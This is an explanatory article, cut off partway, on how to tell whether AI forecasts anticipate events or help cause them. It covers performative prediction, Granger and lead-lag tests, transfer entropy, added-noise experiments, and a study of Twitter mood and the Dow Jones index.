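# Telling whether AI forecasts anticipate events or help cause them

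## Forecasts that anticipate events and forecasts that change them

A forecast is a claim about a future event, often with a probability attached. A meteorologist who publishes a 90 percent chance of rain may lead people to carry umbrellas, but the forecast does not change the chance of rain. Many forecasts by artificial intelligence (AI) systems are about people, who do respond to forecasts. When a navigation service predicts that one road will be quick, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a certain clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Both examples come from *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on predictions that affect the events they predict.

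When an AI forecast matches what happened later, the system may have picked up evidence of what was coming, or people may have acted on the forecast and brought the event about. Often both are partly true. The difference matters in practice because only a forecast that works by foresight would still be right if everyone ignored it.

### Private and published forecasts

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) distinguishes private predictions, which cannot change anything because nobody else hears them, from public ones, which can. Anticipation is the part of the forecast's link with the outcome that would remain if nobody acted on the forecast, for example because it was never published. Influence is the change in the outcome that comes from issuing one forecast rather than another. Researchers call a forecast performative if it influences the outcome it is about.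 *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I apologize" carries out an act rather than describing one.

No one can observe the same week both with and without a forecast, but doctors have made a similar comparison with painkillers. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs 2011) describes a design in which one group of patients receives a drug in the usual way and a second group receives it through an intravenous drip without knowing it. The drug acts chemically in both groups, so any extra relief in the first group comes from the patients' belief that they have been treated.

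Statisticians express the same idea as the difference between observing a forecast and setting it. P(Y given F) is the probability of the outcome Y when the forecast happened to be F. P(Y given do(F)) is the probability of Y when someone sets the forecast to F regardless of what the forecaster knows. Suppose that it rains on 30 percent of all days, and on 90 percent of the days when a good forecaster gives a 90 percent chance of rain. Then P(rain given F = 90%) is 0.9. If someone instead posted "90 percent" on randomly chosen days, it would rain on about 30 percent of them, so P(rain given do(F = 90%)) is 0.3. Posting any other number on those days would also give 0.3, so the forecaster anticipates rain but doesn't influence it.

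When forecasts are about people, comparing outcomes across a forecaster's own predictions can mislead badly. Patients whom doctors expect to die and move from curative to palliative care die more often than other patients. We can infer little from this about whether the prediction contributed to their deaths, because the doctors chose those patients for being sicker. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) show that such comparisons have this problem in general, and that assigning predictions at random removes it. Their test assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin flip, then compares the two groups' outcomes.

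The test can require many cases, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the effect. By their formula, if a prediction of 1 raises the chance of the outcome from 30 to 70 percent, about 12 cases per group bring the expected difference up to the usual 5 percent significance threshold. A rise from 50 to 55 percent takes about 770 per group, and a rise from 50 to 51 percent about 19,200. These figures are optimistic, because a trial whose expected result only just reaches the threshold will miss the effect about half the time. The simple version of the test also assumes that predictions affect everyone alike, so an effect that helps some people and harms others could cancel out and go undetected. In addition, few hospitals would assign palliative care at random.

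### Three reasons a signal can come first

When a concert ends, requests for directions surge, and ten minutes later the roads are full. The requests come first, but the crowd's departure causes both, and the roads would fill even if nobody asked for directions. The departure is a common driver, a third factor that affects both the signal and the outcome, possibly at different speeds.

Now suppose that the navigation service has a report of an accident and correctly forecasts a jam on the main road, which is anticipation. If it then sends many of the drivers down a country lane and the lane clogs, the second jam is a result of influence. Kehrenberg and colleagues use the lane to illustrate how a prediction of the fastest route can make itself wrong. All three processes can happen in the same ten minutes, and a log of requests, forecasts and traffic speeds would record them together.

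Setting forecasts at random isolates their influence, because a random forecast contains no knowledge of the event and is unaffected by outside events. Randomising does not distinguish anticipation from a common driver that affects both the forecast and the event, because either link would remain if nobody acted on the forecast. To distinguish them, an analyst has to measure the suspected driver and check whether the forecast still adds information once the driver is known. Timing alone cannot settle either question, even with Granger tests, which economists use to check whether one series helps to forecast another.

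### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A forecast can push an outcome towards what it predicts or away from it. The sociologist Robert Merton named the first case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which describes an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound until a rumour of insolvency spreads. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton contrasts this with Halley's comet, whose orbit no prediction can alter. In a footnote he names the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the predicted event does not happen. The usual term today is self-defeating or self-negating prophecy.

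Hospital forecasts can help cause the outcomes they predict or help prevent them. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) contrast models that estimate a patient's risk of death with models that estimate the risk of a return to hospital after discharge. A high predicted risk of death can lead a clinical team to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. A high predicted risk of return can trigger follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. The first model then looks accurate and the second looks wrong, even though the second may have served its purpose.

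### The response function and its fixed point

In 1928, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that correct public forecasts of the economy were impossible, because any forecast published with authority and reach would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Formal replies came in 1954 from Grunberg and Modigliani, who studied prices, and from Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts that draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

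Both arguments rest on a response function, R, which gives the outcome, or its probability, for each forecast p that could be published. A forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point of R, if R(p) = p, so that it is correct after people have reacted to it. Suppose p and R(p) both lie between 0 and 1. Then the gap R(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1. If R is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly, the gap must be zero for some p in that range, so a self-consistent forecast exists.

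If an event has the response function R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, a published forecast of 0 gives it a 20 percent chance, and a forecast of 1 gives it an 80 percent chance. Setting p = 0.2 + 0.6p gives 0.4p = 0.2, so the self-consistent forecast is p = 0.5.

Suppose too that with no published forecast the chance is 0.2. A forecaster who believes 0.2 and keeps quiet is correct, but publishing that number raises the chance to 0.32. Publishing 0.32 raises it to 0.392, and publishing 0.392 raises it to about 0.435. Each correction closes 40 percent of the remaining distance to 0.5. A published forecast of 0.5 is correct, but publishing it accounts for 0.3 of that 0.5.

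The 1954 result requires continuity, which fails when people act on thresholds, as they often do. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, define a forecast F as correct when F = P(Y given do(F)), the probability of the outcome Y when F is issued, and give an example in which no forecast is correct. Policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak exceeds one half. Distancing prevents an outbreak that would otherwise happen, so the probability of an outbreak is 0 after any forecast above one half and 1 after any other forecast.

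Even where a self-consistent forecast exists, finding it requires knowing R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that real forecasters may never learn it. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) considers a forecaster whose figures guide a policymaker and who wants the smallest squared error. The best forecast corrects in full for the policymaker's reaction and is unbiased if the forecaster knows that reaction exactly, but it is generally biased if the reaction is uncertain. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved.

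### How a forecast can come true and still be a cause

Three events with quite different response functions can produce the same record.

| Response function | Chance if the forecast is 0 | Chance if it is 0.5 | Chance if it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p (self-fulfilling) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| R(p) = 0.5 (no influence) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p (self-defeating) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

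If a forecaster publishes 0.5 every time, the event happens half the time in all three rows. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, and the record doesn't show which row produced it. Only a different forecast would distinguish the rows. A forecaster who is already calibrated has little reason to publish one, although rewarding accuracy can create an incentive to do so.

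Merton wrote that after the bank fails, the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right all along. Biggs makes the point precise with the example of a teacher who believes that a student is gifted. In one sequence, the student is gifted, the teacher notices, and the student does well. In the other, the teacher's belief leads to better teaching, which makes the student do well. Both sequences look the same to the teacher and student, who naturally assume the first because it is common. But if the teacher had believed the student mediocre, the student would still have done well only in the first sequence.

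Psychologists have tried to create that alternative by telling teachers that certain randomly chosen students had especially high potential, then comparing those students with their classmates at the end of the year. Biggs considers such experiments the strongest available proof that arbitrary beliefs can be self-fulfilling. He also warns that later trials may understate the effect, because teachers may have grown suspicious of psychologists bringing lists of talented children after the press reported the first findings.

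In a bank run, the bank survives if depositors expect it to survive and fails if they expect it to fail, so either forecast comes true if depositors believe it. Palacio-Vera finds this pattern in groups made up almost entirely of what he calls "trackers", people who do what they expect others to do. In such a group, a correct public prediction can exist even when no correct private one does. A forecaster whom everyone believes could then be right with either forecast, and would in effect choose the outcome.

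### Learning and steering

Machine learning took up the problem late. Engineers usually train a model on past data and assume that putting it to use will leave the source of the data as it was. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped that assumption and let the data depend on the model. Write θ for a new model, φ for the model now in use, and D(θ) for the data that people generate once θ is running. Risk(θ, D) is the average error of θ on data D. The error that counts after launch, which the field calls performative risk or PR, is the error of θ on the data θ itself brings about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split it in two:

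PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's error on the world as it stands. A developer lowers it by learning, which means finding patterns that already exist. The bracket is the change in error from steering, as people adjust to the new model. Suppose a new video model mispredicts 20 clicks in 100 on data from before its launch and 12 in 100 afterwards. If nothing else has changed, the bracket is −8, and the model has become more accurate by making viewers more predictable. In the example of the navigation service and the country lane, the bracket is positive because drivers' reactions to the forecast increase its error.

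The condition "if nothing else has changed" is hard to meet. Fybish and Susnjak separate shifts in data that a model causes from shifts that would have happened anyway, such as a hospital's patients getting older. Simply comparing error before and after launch counts both kinds of shift as steering.

Repeated retraining can completely hide a model's effect on the outcomes it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it best fits the data that its own use produces, and they proved that retraining converges on such a model when people respond mildly enough to its predictions. The climb from 0.2 to 0.5 is a small example of this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the resulting data never contradict the model, even when a different model would have made smaller errors.

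### What scale adds

How strongly a forecast influences events depends on how many people act on it, how large their actions are relative to the thing forecast, and whether they act in the same direction. Suppose 10,000 people read the same AI-generated share tip and each trades $1,000. If all of them buy, they place $10 million of orders. That equals two days' trading for a small company whose shares trade at $5 million a day, but only 0.2 percent of one day's trading for a large company whose shares trade at $5 billion a day. If 5,500 of the readers buy and 4,500 sell, their net buying is only $1 million. When the forecast concerns a single patient, one doctor acting on it is enough to influence what happens to that patient.

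The effect of route recommendations on traffic can reverse as more drivers follow them. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome with routes from Google Maps, TomTom and other services. They raised the share of randomly chosen drivers who followed the recommendations from zero to 100 percent in ten-point steps. At low shares, traffic spread over slightly more roads than before. Past a threshold of roughly 25 to 50 percent, it began to concentrate, and at full adoption drivers in Florence used 12 to 14 percent fewer road segments than with no navigation service. In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions fell at first, but in Rome high adoption of some services raised them above the starting level, by as much as 9 percent for Bing Maps. The simulated services based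 their routes on typical traffic conditions and could not react to the jams they created, so a live service might concentrate traffic less.

Competition does not always stop firms' predictions from changing people's behaviour. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure called performative power, which is how far a firm can shift people's behaviour by changing its predictions. In a simple model they developed with colleagues, two firms offering interchangeable services are enough to reduce each firm's power to zero. But firms that could not shift traffic alone can still shift it together if they all recommend the same roads. The routes that different navigation services recommended for the same trip overlapped by 68 to 97 percent, and when Cornacchia and colleagues let drivers choose among several services, the results were much the same as with one.

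## What lead-lag and Granger tests can and cannot show

Analysts comparing AI forecasts with later events usually start with the timing. Two series have a lead-lag relation when one tends to move before the other, as when an AI system's daily score for a company tends to rise the day before the company's share price does. Several statistical tools measure such patterns, but none can show on its own whether the forecasts anticipated events or helped cause them.

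### The Granger test step by step

The economist Clive Granger proposed the standard test in 1969, building on an idea from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. A signal "Granger-causes" an outcome if adding the signal's past values to the outcome's own past values improves forecasts of the outcome. Despite the name, a positive result does not show that the signal causes the outcome.

Let s(t) be the AI system's score on day t, and let r(t) be the share's return, the percentage change in its price that day. The test has four steps.

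1. Regress the return on its own past: r(t+1) = c + a₁r(t) + a₂r(t−1) + … + error. The regression chooses the coefficients that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. Call that sum RSS₀.
2. Add the signal's past, b₁s(t) + b₂s(t−1) + …, and fit the regression again. Call the new sum of squared errors RSS₁. It can't exceed RSS₀, because extra terms never worsen the fit.
3. Check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce, using F = [(RSS₀ − RSS₁)/q] / [RSS₁/(n − k)]. Here q is the number of signal terms added, n is the number of days and k is the number of coefficients in the longer regression. If the signal's past is useless, F is usually close to 1. With one signal term and 250 days, F exceeds 3.9 by chance only 5 percent of the time.
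4. Swap the two series and repeat, to see whether past returns help to forecast the signal.

The two tests can show a link in one direction, both directions or neither. A link from returns to the signal may mean that the AI system is reading news stories about price moves that have already happened. Analysts can also add the histories of other series, such as the overall market, to both regressions. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a definition that isn't limited to linear relationships. It treats one series as non-causal for another if changing the entire history of the first would leave the predicted next value of the second unchanged.

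### Choosing lags and removing drift

The analyst has to choose how many past days, or lags, to include. With too few, the regression can miss a slow link or produce a false one. For example, if returns depend on last week's returns and the signal also reflects last week's returns, leaving last week out makes the signal look informative. With too many lags, the regression starts to fit noise.

Researchers often choose the number of lags with a formula such as the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises each added coefficient. *Meta-Granger causality testing* reports that in small and moderate samples this criterion tends to pick too many lags, and that the resulting models produce more false findings of Granger causality. Bruns and Stern, in *Lag length selection and p-hacking in Granger causality testing*, found the same tendency in simulations that also covered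 p-hacking, the practice of selecting statistically significant results for publication. If an analyst tries ten lags one at a time at the 5 percent level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Fixing the lags in advance and testing them jointly avoids this increase in false positives.

The usual test also assumes that the series are stationary, meaning that their averages, variances and correlations over time stay the same. Share prices aren't stationary, because they wander. Two unrelated wandering series often appear linked because each drifts in one direction for long stretches, so analysts usually replace prices with returns. If they are unsure whether a series wanders, they can add extra lags to the regression and leave those lags out of the test. *Inference in Non-stationary High-Dimensional VARs* (Hecq, Margaritella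 and Smeekes, 2023) extended this method to systems with many series and proved that only the series under test need the extra lags.

These precautions make a Granger result more reliable as evidence about forecasting. They matter especially for AI signals because researchers have used the test so often on social media and share prices. *Bibliometric Analysis of Granger Causality Studies* ranks a study of Twitter mood and the Dow Jones index fifth among the most cited Granger publications.

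### Measuring leads between unevenly timed trades

Lagged cross-correlation is a simpler tool that correlates today's change in X with the change in Y on each of several earlier and later days. If the correlations are stronger when Y comes later, X leads. Unlike the Granger test, this method doesn't control for Y's own past.

Over short periods, one share can appear to lead another just because it trades more often. One may trade every second and the other every 20 seconds. Researchers commonly fill the gaps by carrying each share's last price forward until its next trade. The price of the less traded share is then often out of date, so it appears to follow the other. Huth and Abergel (2011) demonstrated this in *High Frequency Lead/lag Relationships* by simulating pairs of prices that moved at exactly the same time, with a correlation of 0.8, and recording each price only at random moments.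 When they carried last prices forward, the more frequently recorded price seemed to lead, and the false lead grew with the difference in trading activity.

The Hayashi–Yoshida estimator avoids the problem by using only actual price changes. It multiplies each change in X by every change in Y whose time interval overlaps with it, adds up the products, and scales the total:

ρ = Σ xᵢyⱼ (over overlapping intervals) / √(Σxᵢ² × Σyⱼ²)

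Suppose X gains 2 cents between seconds 0 and 4 and loses 1 cent between seconds 4 and 6. Y gains 1 cent between seconds 0 and 3 and loses 1 cent between seconds 3 and 6. Multiplying the changes in each pair of overlapping intervals gives 2, −2 and 1, which add up to 1. The squared changes sum to 5 for X and 2 for Y, so the correlation is 1/√(5 × 2), or about 0.32. To look for a lead, the analyst moves all of Y's times back by a chosen number of seconds and repeats the calculation. *Estimation of the lead-lag parameter from non-synchronous data* (Hoffmann, Rosenbaum and Yoshida, 2013) proved that a method based on this idea finds the true delay as the data become denser.

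Huth and Abergel applied the estimator to trades from March to May 2010. A future on France's CAC 40 share index, a contract to trade the index at a later date, led shares in the oil company Total by an average of 0.6 seconds. To check whether uneven trading had produced the lead, they simulated prices that moved at the same time, sampled them at the real trading times, and found no lead. Across the markets they studied, the leading asset's past moves predicted the direction of the lagging asset's next move about 60 percent of the time. A simple trading strategy made no money because the gap between buying and selling prices was larger than the predicted gain.

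Even this well-measured lead has more than one plausible cause, and the cross-correlation does not separate them. Prices of heavily traded assets tend to adjust to news faster, so the futures contract may react to the same news a moment before Total's shares do. Huth and Abergel also suggest that some traders watch the futures contract and trade the shares once it has moved, in which case the contract's price would be influencing the share price.

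### Transfer entropy

Transfer entropy measures how much a signal's past reduces uncertainty about the next value of an outcome, once the outcome's own past is known. Entropy, written H, is a measure of uncertainty, so the definition is:

T = H(next r, given past r) − H(next r, given past r and past s)

Transfer entropy doesn't require a linear relation. A signal that comes before large price moves in either direction has no linear relation with returns, so an ordinary Granger test would miss it, but transfer entropy from the signal to returns would be positive.

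Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for data that follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the many-variable form of the bell curve. *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (Barnett, Barrett and Seth, 2009) proves that the usual measure of Granger causality is exactly twice the transfer entropy. That measure is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the error variance without the signal to the error variance with it. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) uses the equivalence to show that a weakness of the Granger measure, a penalty imposed by correlation, also applies to transfer entropy.

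With other kinds of data, transfer entropy can detect more patterns, but it is harder to estimate and to test for significance. It also measures only prediction. Barnett and colleagues write that only perturbing a system and observing the consequences can unambiguously identify its physical causal structure.

### Two worlds with the same test results

In world A, the AI system reads news that the market takes a day to absorb. Its score s(t) reflects that news, and the price would move the next day even if nobody saw the score. In world B, the score is pure noise, but traders believe it. They buy the next day when it is high and sell when it is low. In both worlds,

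r(t+1) = 0.5 s(t) + e(t+1)

where s and e are independent of each other and from day to day, and each has a variance of 1. The variance of returns is 0.5² + 1 = 1.25, of which the signal accounts for 0.25. The share of variance explained, R², is therefore 0.2. Over 250 trading days, with one lag of each series, F is about (0.2/0.8) × 247, or 62. That is far above the threshold of 3.9.

| | World A: the score reads news | World B: traders follow noise |
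|---|---|---|
| Slope of tomorrow's return on today's score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R² | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| F over 250 days | about 62 | about 62 |
| Transfer entropy (natural-log units) | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Link from past returns to the score | none | none |
| Average return after someone sets the score to 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Only the last row differs, because it describes setting the score (an intervention) rather than observing it. Ten years of data instead of one would make the estimates more precise, but they would still match.

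Most real signals probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Let p(t) be the score that the system publishes and s(t) its reading of the news, and suppose that

r(t+1) = 0.3 s(t) + 0.2 p(t) + e(t+1)

The 0.3 is anticipation and the 0.2 is influence. If the system publishes its reading, then p = s, and a regression gives a slope of 0.5. The slope would be the same if anticipation were 0.5 and influence 0, as in world A, or if anticipation were 0 and influence 0.5, as in world B.

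Adding the news to the regression as a control doesn't help. *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models* (Eichler and Didelez, 2012) gives conditions under which a Granger-style coefficient equals the effect of an intervention. Roughly, the regression must include enough other series to account for everything that affects both the signal and the outcome. For an AI forecast, that includes the information the system used. But if the forecast is a fixed calculation from that information, it no longer varies once the analyst controls for the information, so the regression can't estimate its effect.

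*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves a general form of this result. When a system's predictions are a deterministic function of its inputs, no amount of data on inputs, predictions and outcomes can identify the predictions' effect without further assumptions. The paper compares the problem to separating the effects of two perfectly correlated variables in a regression.

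### Adding random noise to the published signal

The operator of the system can break the tie between the reading and the published score. Each day it draws a random number u(t), unrelated to the news or to anything else, and publishes p(t) = s(t) + u(t). Substituting this into the equation above gives

r(t+1) = 0.5 s(t) + 0.2 u(t) + e(t+1)

A regression of returns on s and u now gives 0.5 for s and 0.2 for u. Since u contains no news, it can affect returns only through people who act on the published score, so its coefficient measures the score's influence. Subtracting 0.2 from 0.5 leaves 0.3 for anticipation. The coefficient on u would be 0 in world A and 0.5 in world B. The analyst needs the record of u because regressing returns on the published score alone would mix the two effects.

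As with any randomised forecast, the remaining 0.3 could still come from a common driver.

In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013), Wager, Chamandy and colleagues developed the method for a search engine. Their example is a model that predicts whether a search result is "newsy", based partly on how often people click on it. If the search engine features results the model rates as newsy, people click on them more, and the model then rates them as newsier. The method adds a little noise to today's predictions and measures how the noise changes the model's predictions in the next period. The outcome is another prediction rather than an event in the outside world, but the reasoning is the same.

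More noise makes the estimate more precise. In the example above, the standard error of the coefficient on u is roughly 1/(σ√n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n is the number of days. With σ = 0.5 and 250 days, it is about 0.13, too large to distinguish an influence of 0.2 from zero reliably. An 80 percent chance of detecting that influence at the 5 percent level requires about 780 days, or three years of trading. With σ = 0.1, it requires about 19,600 days, or 78 years. Testing many shares at once reduces the time needed, but not in proportion to the number of shares, because shares tend to move together.

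More noise also makes the published forecast less accurate. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) describes this trade-off, and adds that noise can reveal "rogue" uses of a published signal, where other systems depend on it without its operators' knowledge. Wager and colleagues limit the loss of accuracy by first removing the part of the next prediction that today's prediction already explains. They tested this method without live users, by adding simulated feedback, using their own rules, to about 100,000 records from a search engine's logs. The method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, even though the rules broke one of its assumptions.

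The noise method works only if traders don't know u, since they would otherwise subtract it. Small amounts of noise show only how people respond to slightly different forecasts, and a much larger change might have a disproportionate effect. The method also can't measure effects that are the same regardless of the forecast's value, such as investors paying more attention to a company merely because an AI system covers it. To measure those, the operator would have to withhold some forecasts. In some settings, noise is unacceptable. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that randomising credit predictions would mean giving applicants random interest rates, which lending regulations rule out.

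They also identify two situations in which ordinary records can reveal influence without added noise. In the first, a system turns a continuous score into a category, such as "high risk" above a cutoff. People just above and just below the cutoff are nearly identical but receive different predictions, so a jump in outcomes at the cutoff shows the prediction's effect there. In the second, the prediction follows a more complicated formula than the outcome. For example, if income depends linearly on education but the prediction follows a curve, then a matching curve in later incomes must come from people's responses to the prediction. Both approaches rest on assumptions about how the inputs affect the outcome, and both require the operator to have kept a record of each prediction, a requirement Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also stress in their survey.

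### Common drivers that arrive at different times

A Granger test can find a strong link between two series that have no effect on each other. Eichler and Didelez give an example in which a hidden factor Z reaches one series after one day and another after two. A simplified version, in which neither series affects the other, is

X(t) = Z(t−1) + noise
Y(t) = Z(t−2) + noise

If Z and both noise terms have a variance of 1, today's X explains a quarter of the variance in tomorrow's Y, because both contain the same value of Z. Over 250 days, F is about 82, higher than in either of the two worlds. Changing X would not affect Y. But the reverse test finds no link from Y to X, so the results look like clear one-way causation from X to Y.

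For example, X could be an AI system's summary of online opinion about a company and Y the company's weekly sales. A product recall would affect opinion within hours and sales within weeks, so the summary could help predict sales even if it had no effect on them. Adding the recall's past to both regressions would remove this false link, but only if analysts know to measure it. According to *Inferring causation from time series in Earth system sciences*, two-series tests do not explicitly account for common drivers or indirect links through a third series. Transfer entropy has the same weakness. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) examined branching networks in which each element affects only those below it. Without suitable controls, transfer entropy indicated many links between elements with no direct connection.

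Share prices have so many possible drivers that controlling for all of them in a regression can leave too little data to estimate anything well. Tsapeli, Musolesi and Tino (2017), in *Non-parametric causality detection*, propose matching instead. They pair days that had different social media sentiment but were similar in other respects, such as the performance of other large companies, and compare returns. Matching doesn't require specifying the form of the relation. It also doesn't control for drivers that nobody measured, a limitation they acknowledge in all non-experimental studies.

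### Effects that are too fast, circular or self-cancelling

Timing tests can also miss influence that exists. The usual Granger test looks only at earlier time steps, so it can't detect an effect that ends within a single step. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (2024) gives the example of rain that runs off a small watershed within hours, so the rain and runoff appear simultaneous in daily data. Trading programs can react to an AI signal in less than a second. If the whole reaction happens on the day of the signal, and signals are unrelated from day to day, a Granger test on daily data finds nothing. The same-day correlation may be strong, but it doesn't show which way the influence runs. In Huth and Abergel's data, the leads of a second or less tended to disappear at longer time scales.

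Coarse data can create false links as well as hide real ones. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) generated data in which one series drove another, then either skipped observations or averaged them in blocks. Two modified tests performed better than the standard Granger test and produced no false causality. One compares the strength of the link in the two directions, and the other also compares the results with those from the same data run backwards in time. The effect of coarse data depends on the process, and *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* (2016) notes that false links do not arise in its simplest model. Better data or a modified test can correct the apparent direction of a link, but worlds A and B would still look identical even in perfectly timed data.

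When the signal and returns affect each other, a Granger test's one-day coefficient can understate the signal's total effect. Suppose that one extra unit of signal raises the next day's return by 0.5, and that the AI system takes price moves as input, so a return of 1 raises the next day's signal by 0.4. One extra unit of signal today then raises returns by 0.5 tomorrow, 0.1 two days after that, 0.02 two days later, and so on, for a total of 0.625. A Granger test would correctly find links in both directions, but its one-day coefficient would be only 0.5. If part of that coefficient reflects anticipation, the 0.625 total overstates the signal's influence. Regressing each later day's return on today's random noise u would measure the signal's influence alone.

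The accuracy and influence of a self-defeating forecast can cancel out in the data. Suppose anticipation contributes 0.3 to the slope and influence contributes −0.3. The overall slope is zero, and an analyst might conclude that the forecast neither anticipates nor affects the outcome. With random noise in the predictions, the −0.3 would appear in the coefficient on u. A system that predicts which students will drop out can look useless in the same way as the hospital forecasts of readmission. If tutoring lowers the dropout rate of flagged students from 40 percent to the 10 percent seen among the rest, both groups drop out at the same rate.

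Markets tend to produce such cancellations. If a signal reliably comes a day before a price rise, traders who notice will buy at once, and the next day's rise shrinks. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict*, argues that competition pushes the profit from any usable signal down towards the cost of trading on it. A signal's Granger link can therefore fade because more traders are using the signal, even as its influence on prices grows.

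Predictions can also influence the people in the data differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers predictions that affect both an app's existing and potential users. In the worst case, existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. A test on existing users would then overstate how accurate the system would be after a wider launch.

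### Whether the price change lasts

Finance researchers often look at what happens after the initial price move. New information about a company's profits should change its share price permanently. If traders are merely following a signal, their buying pushes the price above what the company is worth, and other investors can profit by selling until it falls back. A return towards the earlier price, called a reversal, is therefore a sign of trading pressure.

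An analyst can separate the two worlds by testing whether the initial price move reverses. In both worlds, the price rises by 0.5 percent on average after a score of 1. It stays there in world A but falls back over the following days in world B. The analyst can regress the total return over, say, the 20 days after the initial move on the original score. The slope is about 0 in world A and about −0.5 in world B. If anticipation accounts for 0.3 percentage points of the initial rise and influence for 0.2, the slope is about −0.2.

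Reversals are hard to detect because unrelated price moves add up over the waiting period. If daily noise has a variance of 1, 20 days of noise have a variance of 20. Detecting a reversal of 0.2 with 80 percent probability would then take about 3,900 trading days of data on a single share, or nearly 16 years. A study of one share that finds no reversal over a year or two is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

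Influence can also last. Merton's bank failed, so its shareholders' losses were permanent. A favourable AI rating could raise a company's share price enough for it to raise money cheaply and invest, making it more valuable than it would have been. Mispricing without such effects on the company can also persist for a long time if it is expensive to correct. An investor who thinks a price is too high may face fees for borrowing shares, financing costs and limits on capital, which are among the obstacles to trading that Noguer i Alonso lists.

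Conversely, a price can reverse after a forecast that had no influence on it. For example, an AI system might correctly predict that a large fund will have to sell its shares to repay investors. The price falls when the fund sells and recovers afterwards. Prices can also reverse after real news if traders overreact to it. In both cases, the reversal shows that part of the move was temporary, but not that the AI system's signal caused it.

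Persistence is useful evidence when the forecast is unlikely to have changed the company itself and there was no other source of temporary pressure. This evidence is more convincing if the size of the reversal also varies with how many people could have seen the signal.

### Uses of timing tests

A Granger test is enough for someone who only wants a good forecast. The score is equally useful in worlds A and B as long as the AI system and its audience stay the same, but a forecasting rule that uses the score can lose accuracy when the system changes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show how much accuracy a rule loses if analysts fit it under one model and use it under another. For squared error and a linear effect, the added error is the square of the influence times the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. If that average is 1, the added error is zero in world A,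 0.04 when influence is 0.2, and 0.25 in world B.

Timing can also rule out influence in individual cases. If a share price jumped at 9:58 and the AI system published its forecast at 10:00, the forecast did not cause the jump unless someone saw it early. This check requires accurate timestamps for when people could first act on the forecast, which may be later than when the system produced it.

Lead-lag estimates also help researchers decide which signals are worth adding noise to in an experiment, how soon to look for an effect and how finely to record the data. If traders usually respond within a second, an experiment that compares closing prices will mostly measure the effects of other news that day.

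## Social media sentiment and share prices

In October 2010, three researchers released a paper reporting that changes in the mood of Twitter users came two to six days before moves in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies. Newspapers and television channels around the world covered the paper, and a hedge fund set out to trade on the idea. When two other researchers retested it on the same months of 2008, most of the effect disappeared. More recently, researchers have asked whether posts and answers written by AI chatbots predict price moves, follow them or help cause them.

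### How Twitter calm came to predict the Dow

*Twitter mood predicts the stock market* (Bollen, Mao and Zeng, 2011) began with 9.85 million tweets that about 2.7 million users posted between 28 February and 19 December 2008. The researchers kept tweets in which people described their own state, using phrases such as "I feel" or "makes me", and removed those with web links.

They measured mood with two software tools. OpinionFinder compared the number of positive and negative tweets each day. GPOMS, which they built, scored six moods: calm, alert, sure, vital, kind and happy. They started its vocabulary with 72 terms from a psychological questionnaire and expanded it to 964 by adding words that often appear alongside those terms on web pages.

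They then ran Granger tests of whether past mood helped to forecast the Dow. They tested seven mood series at seven lag lengths, from one to seven days, which made 49 tests on data up to 3 November. Calm was significant at the 10 percent level at every lag from two to six days, with p-values between 0.013 and 0.065. A p-value is the chance of a result at least that strong if mood had no link with the Dow. Only two of the 42 tests on the other six series were significant at the same level.

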